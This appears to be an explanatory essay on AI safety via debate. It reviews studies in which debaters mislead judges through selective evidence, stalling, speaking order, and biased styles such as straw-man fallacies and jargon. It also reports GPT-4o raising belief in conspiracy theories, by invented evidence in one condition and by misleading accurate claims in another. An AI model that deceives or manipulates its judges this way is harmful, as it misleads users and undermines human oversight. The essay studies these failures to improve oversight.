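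With one round fewer, the judge's estimate can be far from the truth. Suppose a machine works only if all four of its parts are sound. All four are, but the judge gives each only a 10% chance of being sound. In three rounds, Alice can show that three parts are sound, while Bob uses his turns to state irrelevant truths, such as the colour of the casing. The judge ends up only 10% confident that the machine works. In the paper's worst case, the judge thinks a sound part is almost impossible, so the estimate is effectively 0 when the truth is 1.

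This can happen even when no debater is assigned a false answer to defend. Here the debaters choose their own answers, and the best answer is whatever estimate the debate will produce, so both say 10%. Free choice leads them to agree on an error in this case, although Irving and colleagues hoped it would lead debaters to the truth.

The example is less damning than it looks. If the judge's probabilities are accurate, only one machine in 10,000 has four sound parts. The judge also misses a clue. If the fourth part were broken, Bob could have shown that in a single turn, but he talked about the casing instead. A judge who wondered why would conclude that the fourth part is sound. Kovařík and Carey acknowledge that their judge ignores the debaters' reasons for choosing their evidence.

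Debate fails more often on other questions. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of five switches are on, and each is equally likely to be on or off. Until the judge has seen all five, the chance of an odd number is still 50%. In a four-round debate, neither debater can reveal all five alone, so either can keep the judge at 50% by refusing to help reveal them.

Suppose instead that all five switches are on, but the judge gives each only a 1% chance of being on. Its confidence in "odd" starts at 5%. As it learns the state of each switch, its confidence goes to 96%, 3%, 98%, 1% and finally 100%. The judge is nearly certain at every stage and wrong at half of them. This would almost never happen to a judge with accurate probabilities, but it could happen often to one who badly underestimates how many switches are on. Whoever speaks last can have a large advantage in such a debate. Kovařík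 and Carey therefore suggest checking how much the result depends on the speaking order, and distrusting the debate if the effect is large.

### Running out of time

A debater can also use true statements to stall. Say Alice argues that a grant application is valid. Bob points out that it arrived after the deadline, and Alice replies that the applicant had an extension. Bob points out that it is over the page limit, and Alice replies that the funder had waived the limit. Alice can answer each problem, so the application is still valid, but each answer takes her a turn, or three turns if it requires three facts. If the debate ends while a problem is unanswered, the judge sides with Bob.

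Short debates also favour the side with the strongest few facts. In a version of the model where each fact is independent evidence, the judge adds up log-likelihood ratios, as in Chen and colleagues' proof. Suppose the true answer has 20 facts in its favour, each worth 1, while the false answer has three, each worth 2. A judge who starts undecided and hears three facts from each side reaches 3 − 6 = −3, which means 95% confidence in the wrong answer. The total returns to zero after six rounds, and once every fact is revealed it is 20 − 6 = 14, which means near certainty in the right answer.

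Some questions are easier, such as those where each feature can matter at most half as much as the one before. After 16 rounds, the debate's outcome on such a question differs from the truth by at most a sixteenth of the full range, even if each statement reveals only one binary digit of a feature.

### The best of fifty documents

Selection also changes how much evidence a true statement provides. Suppose each document supports a claim 60% of the time if the claim is true and 10% if it is false. The judge starts 70% confident in the claim, and the debater defending it shows one supporting document.

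| Documents the debater could choose from | Chance of having a supporting one if the claim is true | Chance if the claim is false | What the judge's confidence should be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 10% | 93% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 65% | 78% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 99.5% | 70% |

The document is genuine in every row, but when the debater can choose it from 50, it gives the judge almost no information. A judge who overlooks the selection will be 93% confident in every row.

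Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, tested whether people make this mistake. In their experiment, a sender saw between one and 50 pieces of evidence about a hidden quantity and could show at most one or three of them, but could not fake any. The receiver knew how many pieces there were and had to guess the quantity, and the sender wanted the guess to be as high as possible.

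Most senders showed their most favourable evidence. Receivers became more sceptical as the pool of evidence grew, but not sceptical enough, and they guessed too high in every version. Their errors were of similar size when senders withheld evidence, but selection did more damage overall because senders selected evidence much more often than they withheld it. A minority of senders did not show favourable evidence when it would have misled the receiver. These senders were honest by disposition, and no check on the evidence would have required them to be.

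These senders had no opponent. If an opponent in the example with 50 documents could also show one document, the judge would almost always see one for the claim and one against it, whether or not the claim was true. If each debater could show ten, the debate would become informative, because a false claim has only about five supporting documents on average and its defender would usually run out before reaching ten.

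### The same story told in different ways

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* examines how debaters present facts as well as which ones they choose. For each of four detective stories, one language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. Both models had the whole story and were instructed to keep to its facts. They could interpret the evidence but not invent any.

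In one story, a diamond necklace disappears at a party. The thief, Fiona Duncan, wore pointed heels that leave dents in the carpet. Colonel Barrow, who is innocent, wore a baggy suit with large pockets. Both facts are in the story, so a debater can make a case against either guest without making anything up.

For each of four stories, the researchers produced one ordinary debate, then had the model rewrite one side's arguments and rebuttals in one of four styles. They made two versions for each combination of side and style, which gave 64 rewritten debates and 68 in total. Each of 369 people read one debate and named the culprit, with a 50-cent bonus for getting it right.

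| Style given to one side | Shift toward that side, in percentage points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring: judging everything against one fact from the opening | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies, such as drawing a general rule from one incident | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon: legal or technical terms for ordinary facts | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Verbosity: a longer case with an extra reason | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
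| All four together | 8.6 | 2.9 to 14.2 |

The debater who spoke first won 67% of the verdicts when it had the altered style and 50% when its opponent did. The overall shift of 8.6 points, about half that gap, is statistically significant (p = .002), but no single style's effect is significant on its own, and the data can't show which style works best.

The researchers also tested each rewritten debate on six model judges and kept it only if at least one moved toward the altered side and none moved away. In the necklace story, two of the six judges originally named Fiona. With a longer case against her, four or five did, and with a longer case against the colonel, one or none did. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of arguments that had already swayed at least one model judge, and an ordinary speech full of jargon might have less effect. But training a debater to win also selects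 for arguments that work, and it does so over far more attempts.

The four styles are not all honest argument, either. The straw man, one of the fallacies, misstates the opponent's position. In the researchers' example, the defence says that one timestamp is uncertain, and the other side replies that the defence wants the jury to distrust every digital record. That reply is false, even if the side making it gets every fact about the crime right. Other fallacies misstate what the evidence shows, which an honest debater wouldn't do.

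In the verbosity test, the longer case included a second reason with its own supporting facts, while the researchers limited the other side to one reason. Judges who moved toward the longer case may have been responding sensibly to the extra evidence, so anchoring and jargon are better tests of presentation alone.

People were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second, so on average they did little better than guessing. By Kovařík and Carey's test this is a bad sign, though here speaking first seems to have helped. The speaking order was fixed within each story, so the comparison is also between two stories and two others, and one pair may have been easier.

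Spotting the altered style may have protected some judges. The 88 judges who correctly identified the altered side had voted for it 48% of the time, while the others had voted for it 63% of the time. But judges were asked to identify the side after giving their verdict, and they may have been more willing to call a side biased if they had just voted against it.

### A rule of accuracy for a single persuader

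In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) measured what changes when a persuader must be accurate. Their set-up resembles consultancy. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with GPT-4o, which was instructed to argue either for or against the theory, and rated their belief again. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false.

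In one study, the prompt allowed the model to invent evidence, while the prompt in the next study required it to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

| | Change in belief, model argues for the theory | False claims | Change in belief, model argues against | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free to invent evidence (814 people) | +11.9 | 22.8% | −12.9 | 4.5% |
| Told to be accurate (818 people) | +4.6 | 5.9% | −11.0 | 4.0% |

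Without the one-sentence rule about accuracy, the model moved people about as far toward a conspiracy theory as away from it. With the rule, it was still good at arguing against the theories but much worse at arguing for them.

Part of the drop came from the model changing sides. Under the rule, it failed to argue for the theory in 14.8% of the conversations where it was supposed to. It often started by listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model argued for the theory, it still raised belief by roughly 8 points, or 64% of its earlier effect. So changing sides explains only about half of the drop, and the rest comes from weaker arguments.

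The model could still mislead people with accurate claims. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief in the theory rose by 5.1 points under the rule and 11.5 points without it. Costello and colleagues say a model can do this by stressing suggestive facts, leaving out context, or placing two true claims side by side so they imply a false one. They distinguish the truth of each claim from the truth of the conclusion it supports, and the rule mostly controlled the truth of the claims.

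An opponent might have supplied the missing context. After the conversations without the rule, another copy of GPT-4o corrected the false claims, and belief in the theories fell to 3.2 points below where it had started. But participants had first read a notice saying that the AI might have given them false information, help that a debater wouldn't normally get. Correcting a false claim is also easier than explaining why a true one is misleading.

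More than the judge's verdict may be at stake. Holland and colleagues point out that a debater could prove that a bridge is unsafe while choosing evidence that suggests its maintenance was neglected.

### What genuine evidence must include, and who could enforce it

To lead a judge to the truth, evidence must be complete as well as true, meaning that no omitted fact would change the verdict. Debaters can still leave out details that don't matter, such as Bali's beaches once the passport has settled whether to go. The judge must also weigh the evidence fairly, so that a document chosen from 50 counts for less than one found on the first try.

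The opponent is the obvious one to supply the facts a debater leaves out, like the rival car dealer, provided it knows them and has enough turns to present them. Kovařík and Carey show how a judge could sometimes tell whether a debate was long enough. Suppose the facts are independent, the debaters reveal their strongest ones first, and the question depends on at most 40 facts. If ten have come out and the last from each side moved the judge's log-odds by no more than 0.1, the other 30 can move them by at most 3 in total, so a judge whose log-odds are above 3 can safely stop.

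A judge can also draw conclusions from what a debater leaves out, as the sceptical car buyer did. But *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) notes that full disclosure breaks down when the amount of evidence is uncertain and a party can't prove that it has no more. Telling the judge how many documents a debater searched would help, though the receivers in Farina and colleagues' study had this information and still trusted the evidence too much.

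Questioning a debater about what it has left out can make verdicts worse. Fluet and Lanzi (2026), in *Adversarial disclosure with cross-examination*, model a court where neither party can lie but either can withhold evidence. A plaintiff shows one favourable document and may be hiding another that would settle the case against it. The defendant's questions sometimes expose the hidden document but sometimes make an honest plaintiff look evasive. In the simplest case, for a given body of evidence, cross-examination only replaces some wrongful wins for the plaintiff with wrongful losses, so the number of errors doesn't fall. Evidence is then less likely to win the case, so the plaintiff looks for less of it and verdicts get worse. Letting the plaintiff's own lawyer ask further questions reduces errors on a given body of evidence, though the plaintiff still has less reason to gather evidence.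 An AI debate with a critic may need a similar right of reply.

Designers could forbid selection, but Farina and colleagues doubt that anyone could enforce a ban, because selection is hard to detect. Requiring senders to show the maximum number of pieces of evidence wouldn't help either, since those with a large pool already do so and choose the best ones. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) proposes penalizing omission instead. Two opposed advocates each control some of the evidence, and the receiver averages whatever they show. The designer decides in advance how much attention each item will get, and an advocate who withholds an item loses the attention assigned to it. Kovařík and Carey suggest a separate debate about whether a debater is arguing fairly, but warn that this might be harder to judge than the original question.

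Whether true statements get fair weight depends more on the judge than on the opposing debater, who can object to jargon or a selective quotation but can't make the judge discount it. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* suggests having judges assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments separately before they decide. Judges were right 77% of the time when their written explanations focused on physical evidence, compared with 46% when they didn't, but the researchers did not test whether telling judges to look for such evidence would help.
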